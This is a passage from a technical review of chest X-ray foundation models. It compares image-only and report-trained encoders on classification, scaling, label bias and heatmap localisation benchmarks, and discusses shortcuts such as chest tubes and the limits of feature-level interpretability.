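|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (one of five, extracted from reports) | 0.985 | 0.842 | MRM |
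| Age group | 0.806 | 0.948 | Medical MAE |
| Discharge within 3 days | 0.760 | 0.794 | MRM |
| Pulmonary hypertension within 12 months | 0.766 | 0.752 | RAD-DINO |
| Readmission within 12 months | 0.607 | 0.613 | RAD-DINO |

Two contrastive encoders, GLoRIA and BioViL-T, did best relative to the others on diagnosis, where the report nearly states the answer. They beat RAD-DINO when training examples were scarce, but RAD-DINO beat both above about 1,000 examples. They had no such advantage on age, where the best encoder was Medical MAE, an image-only model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image.

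Results on the prognostic tasks were mixed. With few training examples, GLoRIA, BioViL-T and MRM all predicted discharge well, perhaps because discharge depends on diagnoses that appear in the reports. For example, a patient with a collapsed lung is unlikely to go home within three days. GLoRIA and BioViL-T showed no such advantage on pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the lung's arteries), where BioViL-T came last at every training size. Familiarity with the images may explain some of the difference, because the discharge images came from MIMIC-CXR, on which BioViL-T and MRM had trained, while the images for pulmonary hypertension and readmission were simulated X-rays that Bergström and colleagues computed from CT scans.

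MRM did well with few examples on all five tasks, even though it also learns from reports. Suppose a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have identical normal reports. A contrastive encoder can give the two images the same embedding without increasing its loss, and may even reduce it, because both images have to match the same text. If MRM's encoder discarded signs of age, such as thinner bones, the report loss might not change, but the image loss would rise. Training on text can therefore add to what the encoder represents without displacing other information.

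Another of Bergström and colleagues' experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of text, because it keeps the encoder fixed and brings in the reports only when training the classifier. A teacher classifier sees both the image and the report, and a student that sees only the image learns from

(1 − λ) × (error against the true label) + λ × (error against the teacher's prediction)

with λ set to 0.75. As a control, other students learned from a teacher that had seen only images. Learning from the report-reading teacher consistently improved predictions of readmission, and with few examples it mattered more than the choice of encoder. For diagnosis it was no better than the control, although the teacher was far more accurate. This is probably because a teacher that can read the diagnosis in the report gives almost the same answers as the labels, which the student already has.

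### The same X-rays for both kinds of training

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, ran the largest comparison on shared data. They continued training the released versions of RAD-DINO and the contrastive encoder MedImageInsight on sets of 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic. Both encoders trained on the same images for the same length of time on the same hardware, but only MedImageInsight received the reports.

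A second version of MedImageInsight was also trained on tube labels, which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o had extracted from the same reports. This version processed each image once with its report and, if labels were available, again with a short text such as "Nasogastric Tube, Endotracheal Tube".

The table shows selected results after training on all 3.5 million images. The measure for outlines is the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point on one outline to the nearest point on the other. A single stray fragment or missing stretch of tube can make it much larger.

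| Test | Measure | MedImageInsight, reports | MedImageInsight, reports and tube labels | RAD-DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, average of 20 | AUPRC | 52.8 | 52.7 | 50.4 |
| Pneumothorax | AUPRC | 81.6 | 81.6 | 77.8 |
| Rib fracture | AUPRC | 51.8 | 51.4 | 46.1 |
| Chest tube present | AUPRC | 97.2 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| Balloon pump in the aorta present | AUPRC | 83.6 | 84.5 | 85.6 |
| Outline of central venous catheter | Distance (lower is better) | 48.3 | 40.0 | 26.9 |
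| Outline of nasogastric tube | Distance (lower is better) | 58.9 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| Findings in generated reports | F1 | 52.4 | 52.3 | 51.1 |
| Misplaced tubes in generated reports | F1 | 33.2 | 37.2 | 41.3 |

MedImageInsight outperformed RAD-DINO on all 20 findings and also gained more from extra data. Ilse and colleagues fitted a curve of the form αxᵏ to the average score, where *x* is the number of images, and got *k* = 0.012 for MedImageInsight and 0.004 for RAD-DINO. Ten times as many images would therefore raise the score by about 2.8% for MedImageInsight and 0.9% for RAD-DINO.

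The two encoders detected whether a tube was present about equally well, but RAD-DINO was much better at tracing where the tube ran and better at helping a language model report misplaced tubes. Reports often omit tubes or mention them only briefly, and contrastive training compares the report with a summary of the whole image, so it does little to help an encoder follow a thin line from one patch to the next.

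The tube labels cut the distance for nasogastric tubes from 58.9 to 49.8 and raised the score for misplaced tubes. This is surprising because the labels contain no locations and come from text that MedImageInsight had already trained on. Contrastive training on whole reports had evidently missed some useful information in them. A short label that names only the tubes leaves the encoder nothing else to match, so any image feature that recurs with "nasogastric tube" gets a stronger training signal.

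This comparison of MedImageInsight with and without tube labels is better matched than the one between MedImageInsight and RAD-DINO. MedImageInsight has 360 million parameters (adjustable weights), compared with RAD-DINO's 87 million, and had already been trained on text and labels before training on any Mayo images. Its architecture also produces coarser feature maps, which Ilse and colleagues had to enlarge for the outlining task. MedImageInsight's size may therefore partly explain why it did better on findings, and its architecture may partly explain why it did worse on outlines.

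### Labels that come from reports

Another problem with MedImageInsight's advantage on findings is that GPT-4o also extracted the test labels from Mayo reports. The test patients were new, but the labels record what Mayo radiologists wrote, and MedImageInsight had trained on millions of examples of their writing.

This can make the worse model look better. In Kobayashi and colleagues' sample, reports left out 44% of enlarged hearts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an enlarged heart and the reports mention 56 of them. If the labels treat "not mentioned" as "absent", 56 images count as positive and 944 as negative. Model A gives the same high score to all 100 enlarged hearts and the same low score to every other image. Model B gives the high score only to the 56 the reports mention.

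Model A has an AUROC of 0.98 against the report labels, and model B has 1.00. AUPRC exaggerates the difference. Model A scores 0.56 because 44 of its 100 detections count as false alarms, while model B scores 1.00. When judged by the actual condition of the patients' hearts, model A has an AUROC of 1.00 and model B has 0.78.

An image contains clues about what a radiologist will mention, though no real model could predict this perfectly. A severe abnormality is more likely to be reported than a mild one, and an image full of tubes may come from an examination done only to check them. Contrastive training with reports, unlike image-only training, rewards an encoder for using such clues. A linear probe on an image-only encoder can still pick up some of them if the probe's training labels come from reports, but the encoder itself was not trained to capture them.

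The advantage of report-trained models shrinks when radiologists label the images directly, as they did for VinDr-CXR. This is expected if report labels favour those models. On the Mayo labels, the released version of MedImageInsight scored 50.3 and the released RAD-DINO 49.6, but on VinDr-CXR they scored 52.0 and 60.2. After both had trained on the 3.5 million Mayo images, MedImageInsight led by 2.4 points on the Mayo labels and by 1.2 on VinDr-CXR, where repeated runs varied by about the same amount.

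The hospital changes along with the source of the labels, so this comparison cannot cleanly isolate label bias. Ilse and colleagues' version of VinDr-CXR also has only about 900 test images, and they suspect that RAD-DINO's original training data and choice of checkpoint happened to suit this dataset. They list disagreement between radiologists, inaccurate reports and mistakes by GPT-4o as sources of label error. GPT-4o's tube labels had an F1 of 0.94 against 115 manually annotated examples, but accurate extraction cannot recover a finding that the radiologist left out of the report.

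### Closer matches

Khan, Husain and colleagues (2026) introduced RadJEPA, an image-only encoder that learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden X-ray regions, whereas MRM reconstructs their pixels. They trained the full model on 839,364 images, so its better results than most text-trained encoders are weak evidence about the value of text. More usefully, they also trained versions of RadJEPA and RAD-DINO on only 197,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, the same number that BioViL-T used along with 174,000 reports.

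Each frozen encoder was connected to the same language model, which was then trained to write findings sections. For the findings named in the generated reports, the F1 was 28.4 with BioViL-T, which had learned from reports, and 31.5 and 31.9 with the smaller versions of RAD-DINO and RadJEPA, which had not. On a second collection, which neither the encoders nor the language model had trained on, the scores were 20.2, 23.8 and 26.8. An image encoder evidently doesn't need to be trained on reports to support report writing. But the gap can't be attributed entirely to text supervision, because BioViL-T is a convolutional network with 27 million parameters and the other two are vision transformers with about 86 million.

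A system whose encoder is trained only on images still picks up the habits of reports, because its language model learns from them. Khan and colleagues examined 200 cases whose original reports mentioned pleural effusion or pneumothorax. The reports generated with RadJEPA wrongly stated that the patient had neither in 33 cases, and those generated with RAD-DINO did so in 37.

*Structure is Supervision* (Laguna, Agostini and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest matched comparison. Its image-only model, MVMAE, learns to restore X-rays with 90% of their patches hidden. It also learns to give similar embeddings to different views from the same examination, such as frontal and side views. MVMAE-V2T has the same encoder, training images and image losses, but adds a decoder that predicts the report word by word from the visible patches. Only the image encoder is kept at test time.

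After fine-tuning on all the available labels from three collections, MVMAE, which trained only on images, had an AUROC of 0.874, and MVMAE-V2T, which also trained on reports, had 0.867. MVMAE also scored higher on each collection separately, by 0.009 to 0.024. For two of the collections, software had extracted the labels from reports and counted unmentioned findings as absent. If this biased the test, it should have favored MVMAE-V2T.

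With fewer labels, the order reversed and MVMAE-V2T did better after fine-tuning. This matches what Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the report loss from MRM. A plausible explanation is that reports teach an encoder distinctions it could otherwise learn from labels, so reports help less when more labels are available.

However, most of the reduction in the number of labels needed did not depend on reports. MVMAE needed about 5,000 labelled examinations to reach an AUROC of 0.80 whether or not it was trained with reports, compared with 50,000 for the same network trained on labels alone. Laguna and colleagues did not tune the weight of the report loss, so a better setting might have removed the small disadvantage of training with reports when all labels were used.

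### What task scores cannot reveal

If two encoders differ only in whether they trained on reports, the difference between their scores on a task measures the effect of the reports on that task. The difference does not show which part of the image either encoder relies on, so a higher score could still come from a shortcut.

Models can learn location-specific features without text. Pérez-García and colleagues took the RAD-DINO embedding of a patch showing a lung nodule and found that the most similar patches in another patient's X-ray also showed a nodule. They chose the examples by hand, so the result shows that such matches occur but not how often.

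Their pneumothorax test shows how hard it is to interpret a score. On CANDID-PTX, another public collection, a linear probe on RAD-DINO detected pneumothorax with an AUPRC of 80.1, compared with 74.9 for MRM and 65.5 for BioViL-T. For detecting chest tubes, the same encoders scored 90.8, 58.2 and 31.1. RAD-DINO, whose higher resolution helped on this collection, may well represent a collapsed lung better. But it also makes chest tubes much easier for a probe to detect, and either advantage would raise the pneumothorax score.

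Ilse and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. When they added tube labels to MedImageInsight's training, its AUPRC on VinDr-CXR rose from 78.6 to 81.4 for enlarged hearts and from 47.7 to 52.6 for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Patients with tubes tend to be sicker, though a tube is not a sign of either condition. Ilse and colleagues suggest that the labels may have helped the model separate devices from disease, or the classifier may have used tubes as a shortcut. They saw no improvement on the much larger Mayo test, which makes a shortcut learned from a small dataset more likely.

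## Do highlighted regions match those radiologists marked?

Task scores cannot show which part of an X-ray a model relies on, so researchers also compare heatmaps with regions that radiologists have marked. If training on reports teaches a model to link words to image regions, the heatmap for "pleural effusion" should be hottest over the fluid. For several findings, the heatmaps usually do match the marked regions, even in models that never trained on such regions, with pneumothorax the clearest exception.

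### Four ways to score a heatmap

Suppose a heatmap has 16 cells and the radiologist's outline covers four of them. The cells inside the outline have values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Outside it, one cell has a value of 0.8, another has 0.6, and the remaining ten have 0.1 each.

The pointing game uses only the cell with the highest value. Here that cell (0.9) lies inside the outline, so the image counts as a hit. The hit rate is the share of images that are hits. If the cell's value fell to 0.75, the image would count as a miss, although the map would look almost the same.

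Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas, so it requires a threshold for what counts as highlighted. At a threshold of 0.5, four cells are highlighted. Two of them are inside the outline, and the highlighted area and the outline together cover six cells, so the IoU is 2/6, or 0.33. The IoU would be 0.20 at a threshold of 0.7 and 0.50 at 0.25, so changing the threshold can affect the result as much as changing the model can. The mean IoU is the average over many images. The Dice score is similar, but divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 0.50 at a threshold of 0.5.

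The contrast-to-noise ratio needs no threshold. The average value is 0.5 inside the outline and 0.2 outside, and the variances are 0.075 and 0.052, so the ratio is 0.3/√0.127, or 0.84.

Another measure is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the outline. Here the values inside the outline sum to 2.0 and those in the whole map to 4.4, so the share is 45%. A uniform map would score 25%, because the outline covers a quarter of the image, and a randomly chosen point would score a hit 25% of the time for the same reason. Both measures therefore favour large findings, and their scores are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the outlines.

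### The first benchmarks

Boecking and colleagues tested BioViL on MS-CXR, a benchmark they built because existing collections either had boxes without matching text or covered few images and findings. They started with MIMIC-CXR examinations that already had marked regions. Some of these regions came from REFLACX, which combines radiologists' eye movements with their dictated reports. Software then proposed matching sentences from the reports. Radiologists reviewed the candidates, rejected bad ones and drew missing boxes. The final set has 1,153 pairs of images and phrases covering eight findings.

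BioViL's contrast-to-noise ratio was 1.42 for consolidation and 1.40 for pleural effusion, but 0.63 for enlarged hearts and 0.48 for pneumothorax. The ratio for enlarged hearts may be low, even though the heart is easy to find, because the boxes are large. A map that highlights only part of a box has a lower average and a wider spread inside it, which reduces the ratio but would not affect the pointing game score.

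Better handling of text improved BioViL's maps. The average ratio was 0.79 with ClinicalBERT as the text encoder and 1.03 with the finished CXR-BERT. Boecking and colleagues also ran a nearly matched test of whether reports improve localisation. BioViL's image encoder had first trained on X-rays alone, so they fitted a linear probe to mark pneumonia in a separate collection before and after the encoder trained with reports. The Dice score rose from 0.570 to 0.614 with all the labelled examples, and from 0.525 to 0.592 with 5% of them. Some of the gain could come from the extra training time, or from starting the second probe from the text embeddings for pneumonia.

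CheXlocalize added radiologists' outlines of ten findings to the validation and test images of Stanford's CheXpert dataset. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients. It also has a human benchmark, for which radiologists marked the most representative point of a finding. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) used CheXlocalize to test seven heatmap methods on classifiers trained with labels. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Its gap with the radiologists was largest for small findings and those with complicated shapes.

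Text-trained models have the same difficulty with small findings. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven vision-language models and found that those that classified better mostly localised better too, and that CARZero did best. But CARZero's hit rate on ChestX-ray14 ranged from 99% for enlarged hearts to 24% for lung nodules, and was 43% for pneumothorax. A model with a good average can therefore still produce maps that are usually wrong for some findings.

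### Splitting reports by concept

In *RadPRISM*, Drexel, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) tried to give each finding its own map. They used 323,562 chest X-rays from 203,602 examinations at a Munich hospital. A language model sorted the text of each German report into 19 concepts chosen by two radiologists, such as the heart, pneumothorax and chest drains. In the invented report on the collapsed lung, "Small left apical pneumothorax, decreased" would go under pneumothorax and "Left chest tube in unchanged position" under chest drains.

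RadPRISM learns one query vector per concept. Through cross-attention, like that in CARZero, the query assigns a weight to every image patch, and the weighted patches form a vector for that concept alone. The weights also serve as the heatmap. Training compares each concept's image vector with the matching text, using a separate two-way contrastive loss for each concept:

L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₁₉) / 19

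The loss for each concept excludes patients whose reports don't mention that concept, so in most cases the model doesn't learn to treat "not mentioned" as "absent". Drexel and colleagues made some exceptions. For example, they added sentences such as "No chest drain in place" to some reports that didn't mention a drain.

However, false mismatches between patients remain. About 60% of the training images had text about pneumothorax, and only 6% of those were positive, so most of the pneumothorax texts in a batch mean the same thing.

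*AlphaRAD* (You, Gao and McIntosh, 2026) makes the opposite trade-off. It compares each image with the findings its own report affirms and with a random sample from a pool of about 200,000 other findings. If two patients' reports affirm the same finding, neither image counts as a mismatch for it. But the method treats every finding a report leaves out as absent.

On new patients from the Munich hospital, RadPRISM's zero-shot AUROC averaged 0.868. A baseline with the same encoders and training images, but with one image vector matched to the whole report, averaged 0.717. The difference is large, and repeated runs varied by less than 0.01. Part of it may come from phrasing, because RadPRISM trains on short texts about one concept, which resemble the short phrases used in the test, whereas the baseline trains on whole reports. CARZero's results also changed noticeably when only the wording changed.

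Drexel and colleagues give no localisation scores for the baseline, so the AUROC comparison does not show that splitting the reports improved the heatmaps. They used CheXlocalize to compare RadPRISM's heatmaps with CARZero's and with the human benchmark. RadPRISM never trained on outlines, and its training with reports used only the Munich images.

| Finding | RadPRISM hit rate | RadPRISM Dice score |
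|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.983 | 0.614 |
| Atelectasis | 0.746 | 0.394 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 0.657 | 0.509 |
| Lung lesion | 0.643 | 0.398 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.600 | 0.353 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.100 | 0.131 |

The hit rates for atelectasis, lung lesions and effusions come from a version that uses images 224 pixels square, to match CARZero. The Dice scores come from the main version, which uses images 518 pixels square. Drexel and colleagues found similar hit rates at both resolutions.

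For enlarged hearts, the hit rate slightly exceeded the radiologists' 0.972. For atelectasis, it was 4.3 times CARZero's 0.172, but that baseline may be unusually low. Luo and colleagues, whose code Drexel and colleagues used to run CARZero, found a rate of 0.51 for atelectasis on ChestX-ray14. The benchmarks use different images and markings, so the rates may differ, but a gap this large makes the 4.3-fold advantage uncertain.

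RadPRISM did poorly on enlarged cardiomediastinum, a widening of the central chest, which contains the heart and great vessels. Its hit rate was 0.657, compared with 0.693 for CARZero and 0.957 for radiologists. Drexel and colleagues point out that their scheme separates the mediastinum from the heart, while the benchmark's outline combines them. This difference could reduce the overlap, but a point in the mediastinum should still fall inside the combined outline, so this difference does not obviously explain the misses.

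The reports also had less influence on these maps than "text supervision" suggests. RadPRISM's image encoder is a version of RAD-DINO, which was trained on X-rays without text, and it stayed frozen throughout RadPRISM's training. A linear probe on the encoder's outputs averaged an AUROC of 0.859, compared with 0.890 for a probe on RadPRISM's concept vectors. The encoder already produced different vectors for patches showing fluid and patches showing clear lung. Training with reports determined which of these features the queries select for each concept, but it could not recover detail the encoder had discarded.

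Drexel and colleagues also asked six radiology residents, supervised by two senior radiologists, to rate RadPRISM's results for 200 X-rays, half from Munich and half from CheXlocalize. Across the 19 concepts, the residents judged 83% of the classifications and 85% of the attention maps correct. RadPRISM can retrieve the most similar descriptions from its training reports, and in 78% of cases at least one of the top three was correct. All three kinds of output were more often correct when the classification agreed with the retrieved description, so disagreement between the two might be a useful warning of errors.

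The 85% rating is a lenient measure of plausibility. Only one resident rated each case, with the model's answer shown beside the map. For most conditions, the sampling guaranteed only two positive and two negative examples in each set of 100 and drew many of the other images at random, so many of the maps must have been for findings the patient did not have. It is hard to say what a correct map of an absent fracture would look like. The residents accepted 99% of the maps for vascular congestion, which has no sharp boundary.

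### Recognising a pneumothorax without pointing to it

On CheXlocalize, RadPRISM classified pneumothorax better than any other finding, with an AUROC of 0.973, but located it worst, with a hit rate of 0.100. CARZero's hit rate for pneumothorax was also low, at 0.182. Few of the test images show a pneumothorax, and RadPRISM's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.300 is about what one hit in ten images would give, so its true hit rate could be considerably higher. But pneumothorax was also BioViL's worst finding on MS-CXR, and CARZero missed more than half of the pneumothorax cases in ChestX-ray14, which has far more of them than CheXlocalize.

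Drexel and colleagues blame image resolution. The thin pleural line is close to the limit of what a 518-pixel image can show. They think both models probably recognised the condition from its context, such as a chest tube or a difference between the two lungs.

Reliance on context would explain how a model can be so accurate while its map highlights the wrong place most strongly. The tube would be a shortcut. A difference between the lungs is better evidence because the collapse itself can cause it, though the most visible difference may lie outside the outline. Drexel and colleagues guarded against a different shortcut by blacking out the upper corners of many training images, where hospitals place position markers. They did not compare patients with and without tubes, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

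The evidence for a resolution limit is also incomplete. If 518 pixels were barely enough, 224 should be worse, but the two versions had similar hit rates. Both resolutions could be too low, or resolution may not be the main problem. Pneumothoraces are also not unusually small targets. The line that marks one is thin, but the air beside it can fill a sizeable region. In the MS-CXR training images, pneumothorax boxes cover 5.0% of the picture on average, compared with 5.5% for effusions, on which RadPRISM did much better.

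Another possibility is that the map is misleading. The encoder mixes information between patches, so a vector at the centre of the lung could carry information about a pleural line at the edge. The model might then be using the right evidence while its heatmap highlights a different region. A low hit rate is not enough to tell whether this is happening or the model is relying on a tube.

The pneumothorax maps did better with residents than in the pointing game. Residents judged 55% of the maps on CheXlocalize images correct and 23% incorrect, with most of the rest partly correct. The 23% was still the highest share of incorrect maps for any concept. Residents also rated images without a pneumothorax, so their 55% and the 10% hit rate describe different sets of cases.

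### Maps from image generators

Models that generate X-rays from text offer another way to localise phrases. In *Generate to Ground*, Nützel, Dombrowski and Kainz (2025) adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator. They added random noise to X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and trained the network to remove it with the help of the report, which a frozen CXR-BERT turned into embeddings. The generator never trained on boxes, and no loss term directly compared words with regions.

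Text enters the generator through cross-attention. When removing noise at each position in the image, the network calculates how much weight to give each word in the report. Words that help remove noise at a position tend to get more weight there, so "effusion" can become associated with the places where fluid appears.

To locate a phrase in a real X-ray, Nützel and colleagues add noise to the image and run the network on it with the phrase as the text input. They record the attention weights at different noise levels and average them over those levels, the network's layers and the meaningful words. For "consolidation in the right lower lobe", the attention map for "right" covers the right side, the map for "lower" covers the lower part, and the map for "consolidation" covers roughly the diseased area. A statistical procedure then divides the averaged map into highlighted and unhighlighted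 pixels.

On MS-CXR, the generator's mean IoU was 0.54, twice BioViL's 0.27. But BioViL's figure is an average over five fixed thresholds, whereas the generator's threshold adapts to each map. The contrast-to-noise ratio, which this difference doesn't affect, improved less, from BioViL's 1.03 to the generator's 1.21. BioViL with a local loss reached 1.14.

Radiology-specific text again helped. Stable Diffusion's original text encoder, trained on general internet data, gave a ratio of only 0.72 in the same kind of system. Results for pneumothorax were again poor. The generator's ratio was 0.45, no better than BioViL's 0.48, and an extra processing step improved the average but lowered the pneumothorax ratio to 0.28. Nützel and colleagues suggest that pneumothoraces vary too much in size and position, or that the reports describe them too briefly.

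### What boxes add

Some systems do learn from marked locations. MAIRA-2 writes reports and gives coordinates for the findings it mentions. Its training data included 73,043 phrases that people had matched to image regions, many from a private collection. Others, such as MedRPG and AGPT, take a phrase and return a box around the region it describes.

Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson (2025), in *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding*, object that MedRPG and AGPT always return exactly one box, although "Bilateral effusions" needs two and "No pneumothorax" needs none. In PadChest-GR, a collection of Spanish reports with boxes for each sentence, 41% of the sentences have no box. Every phrase in MS-CXR has a box, so it cannot be used to test whether a model highlights a region when the finding is absent.

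Their model, MedGrounder, proposes five boxes for every phrase and discards those with low confidence scores. They first trained it on sentences that software had linked to boxes around parts of the anatomy, such as the right lower lung. These links were often wrong or redundant. For example, a sentence that ruled out an effusion could have boxes around both lungs. Zhang and colleagues removed about 80% of the boxes, then trained MedGrounder further on boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings.

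The table shows how often the models returned the correct number of boxes for a phrase, with every box having an IoU of at least 0.5.

| Model | Phrases annotated by people | MS-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGrounder, anatomy boxes only | None | 36.9% | 45.2% |
| MedGrounder, with radiologists' boxes | 815 for MS-CXR, 7,315 for PadChest-GR | 57.0% | 62.2% |
| MAIRA-2 | 73,043 | 49.4% | 60.7% |

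The anatomy boxes help a lot. Without them, training on the radiologists' boxes from MS-CXR gave no exact matches on that benchmark, probably because about 800 phrases are too few to train on. However, the 45.2% on PadChest-GR comes mostly from phrases that need no box. When a phrase needed one box, the version trained only on anatomy boxes was right 18% of the time.

AGPT scored 57.4% overall on MS-CXR, matching MedGrounder, and outperformed it on phrases with one box. AGPT necessarily got every phrase with several boxes wrong.

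Comparing the models' mean IoU for each finding on MS-CXR can show which findings benefit from boxes. BioViL and the image generator trained only on reports and images, while MedGrounder also trained on both kinds of boxes.

| Finding | BioViL | Image generator | MedGrounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Atelectasis | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
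| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Pneumonia | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Consolidation | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Lung opacity | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

This comparison is only rough because MedGrounder's results come from a test split of 155 images, the generator's come from the whole benchmark, and the models turn their outputs into regions in different ways. Still, the generator scored higher on six of the eight findings, even though it was trained without any boxes. MedGrounder scored higher on enlarged hearts, which match an anatomical box closely, and on pneumothorax.

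MedGrounder's pneumothorax result bears on Drexel and colleagues' explanation. Its images measure 640 pixels on the longer side, only slightly more than RadPRISM's 518, yet it scored 75% for pneumothorax on a measure that requires just the centre of each box to fall in the right region. This suggests that images of about this size contain enough information to find many pneumothoraces, and that reports alone don't teach models to do so. But MedGrounder also reads the phrase, which may be "small left apical pneumothorax", while RadPRISM uses the same query for every patient. Given that phrase, MedGrounder could do fairly well by placing a box at the top of the left lung.

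A model trained with boxes also learns the conventions of the people who drew them. When Zhang and colleagues added PadChest-GR to MedGrounder's training, exact matches on MS-CXR fell by 36 percentage points for effusions and 25 for atelectasis. Boxes for these findings tend to be placed differently in the two datasets. Results for enlarged hearts, whose boxes agree closely, were unaffected. There were few test phrases for each finding, but the pattern shows that the region a radiologist marks depends partly on convention.

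Eye tracking could supply locations without anyone drawing boxes, but radiologists also look at areas that turn out to be normal, so their gaze alone does not show where the finding is. The REFLACX dataset links eye movements to dictated reports, but Boecking and colleagues note that it does not fully match phrases to image regions.

### Large organs in fixed positions

Several models score almost perfectly at locating enlarged hearts. RadPRISM's hit rate was 98%, CARZero's was 99% on ChestX-ray14, and MedGrounder placed every box correctly in its small test. These scores are weak evidence that the models recognise enlargement.

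The heart is large and nearly always in the same part of a chest X-ray. In the MS-CXR training images, boxes for enlarged hearts cover 17% of the picture on average, so a random point would land inside about one time in six. A fixed point near the middle of the heart's usual position would land inside much more often, without using any information about the patient.

Localisation tests usually include only patients who have the finding. RadPRISM's query for the heart is the same whether the heart is normal or enlarged, so its map could be hottest over the heart in every patient and get a perfect hit rate without distinguishing enlarged hearts from normal ones. Radiologists usually judge enlargement by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest, so the evidence lies mainly at the edges of both. A map that is hottest at the centre of the heart still counts as a hit, although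 the centre provides little evidence of the heart's size.

Nützel and colleagues tested a model without the patient's image. They gave the generator a phrase and pure noise, so that it produced an imaginary X-ray, and compared the generator's attention map with the box on the real X-ray. With a setting that strengthens the influence of the text, the mean IoU was 0.45. Using the real X-ray throughout raised it only to 0.52. The contrast-to-noise ratio improved more, from 0.77 to 1.23, so the patient's image did make a difference. Without the stronger text setting, the IoU from the phrase alone was 0.29.

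The phrase itself is partly responsible, because "right lower lobe consolidation" already names the location, and a model that knows the layout of a chest can highlight the right lower lung without detecting anything there. A useful control would score a map made from the phrase alone, or the average outline from other patients with the same finding, on the same benchmark. The model's improvement over that control would measure what it got from the particular X-ray. Lung nodules are a harder test than hearts because they are small and can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, and CARZero's hit rate for them was 24%.

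### Why localisation cannot establish faithfulness

A localisation score compares a heatmap with a radiologist's outline without using the model's answer. Replacing RadPRISM's final classification step with a coin toss, while keeping its attention maps, would lower its AUROC to about 0.5 but leave every hit rate unchanged.

RadPRISM's classification step uses the vectors that its attention selects, so its maps have some connection to its answers. But the attention weights do not show whether the classification would have changed without the highlighted region. Better outlines or a stricter overlap threshold would not help, because they would only show more precisely where the finding is. Researchers have to change the image and rerun the model to find out whether a highlighted region affects the answer, as they have done by hiding parts of CheXlocalize and PadChest X-rays.

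## Do the model's internal features correspond to radiologists' terms?

A heatmap marks a region without naming what the model detected there. Researchers therefore also try to describe the model's embeddings in radiologists' language. They can score an image against a long list of phrases from reports, or train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an embedding into simpler signals, and look for words that fit each signal.

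Studies of these features can establish three things about a term like "pneumothorax". The first is that researchers can decode it from the embedding, for example with a linear probe. The second is that the model uses it for its answers. The third is that the signal comes from the pixels that show air around the lung, not from those that show a chest tube. Most of the evidence is about decoding, which is the easiest to test.

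### Describing an image in report phrases

Tianyu Han and colleagues developed CLEAR, a chest X-ray encoder, so that doctors could break a prediction down into phrases from reports. After CLEAR's contrastive training, a language model split reports into short phrases, each stating an observation. For example, it extracted two phrases from "Tiny left pleural effusion. No signs of pneumonia", one per sentence. The final list has 368,294 phrases.

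CLEAR computes the similarity sⱼ between an image and every phrase *j*. A general-purpose text model has already turned each phrase into a vector eⱼ of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning. CLEAR uses the similarities as weights and adds these vectors up:

z = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + s₃e₃ + …

An image that matches many phrases about fluid therefore gets a vector close to theirs. For zero-shot classification, CLEAR compares *z* with the vectors for "pleural effusion" and "no pleural effusion". If labelled examples are available, researchers can train a linear probe with weights *w*, whose score is

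w · z = s₁(w · e₁) + s₂(w · e₂) + s₃(w · e₃) + …

Each term is one phrase's contribution to the score, calculated by multiplying the phrase's similarity to the image by its importance to the classifier, w · eⱼ. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30 with "small left pleural effusion", 0.10 with "no pleural effusion" and 0.05 with "mild cardiomegaly", and the phrases' importances to an effusion classifier are 2, −1 and 0.4. The contributions are then 0.60, −0.10 and 0.02, so the first phrase accounts for most of the score.

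This breakdown is arithmetically correct, but so are others. CLEAR computes 368,294 similarities from an image embedding of only 768 numbers, so most of the similarities repeat information found in others. In an embedding of two numbers, for example, "atelectasis" might be at (1, 0), "effusion" at (0, 1) and "atelectasis with effusion" at (0.6, 0.8). For any image, the similarity with the combined phrase is then 0.6 times the similarity with "atelectasis" plus 0.8 times the similarity with "effusion". A classifier that uses only the combined phrase, with an importance of 1, makes the same predictions as one that uses only the other two, with importances of 0.6 and 0.8, so measuring the predictions cannot determine which phrases a classifier "really" uses.

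The text model, which never processed an X-ray, determines which of these equivalent breakdowns is used. The choice of text model also affects accuracy substantially. When Han and colleagues tried four text models on 200 validation images, CLEAR's average zero-shot AUROC was 0.789 with the one they chose and between 0.607 and 0.692 with the others.

### What the radiologists rated

Han and colleagues trained linear probes for 13 labels and took the ten most important phrases for each. Three radiologists then rated the 130 phrase-label pairs to check whether the phrases made medical sense. On average, they judged 89.8% of the phrases relevant to the diagnosis and 10.2% medically valid but not specific to it. They classed none as artefacts, a category that covered position markers, devices and patterns unique to one hospital.

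The absence of artefacts from the ranking is only limited evidence that a classifier ignores them, because every phrase comes from a report and radiologists rarely write about position markers or a hospital's image processing. If a classifier relied on such a cue, the list might have no phrase for it, and the ranking would show the closest medical phrases instead.

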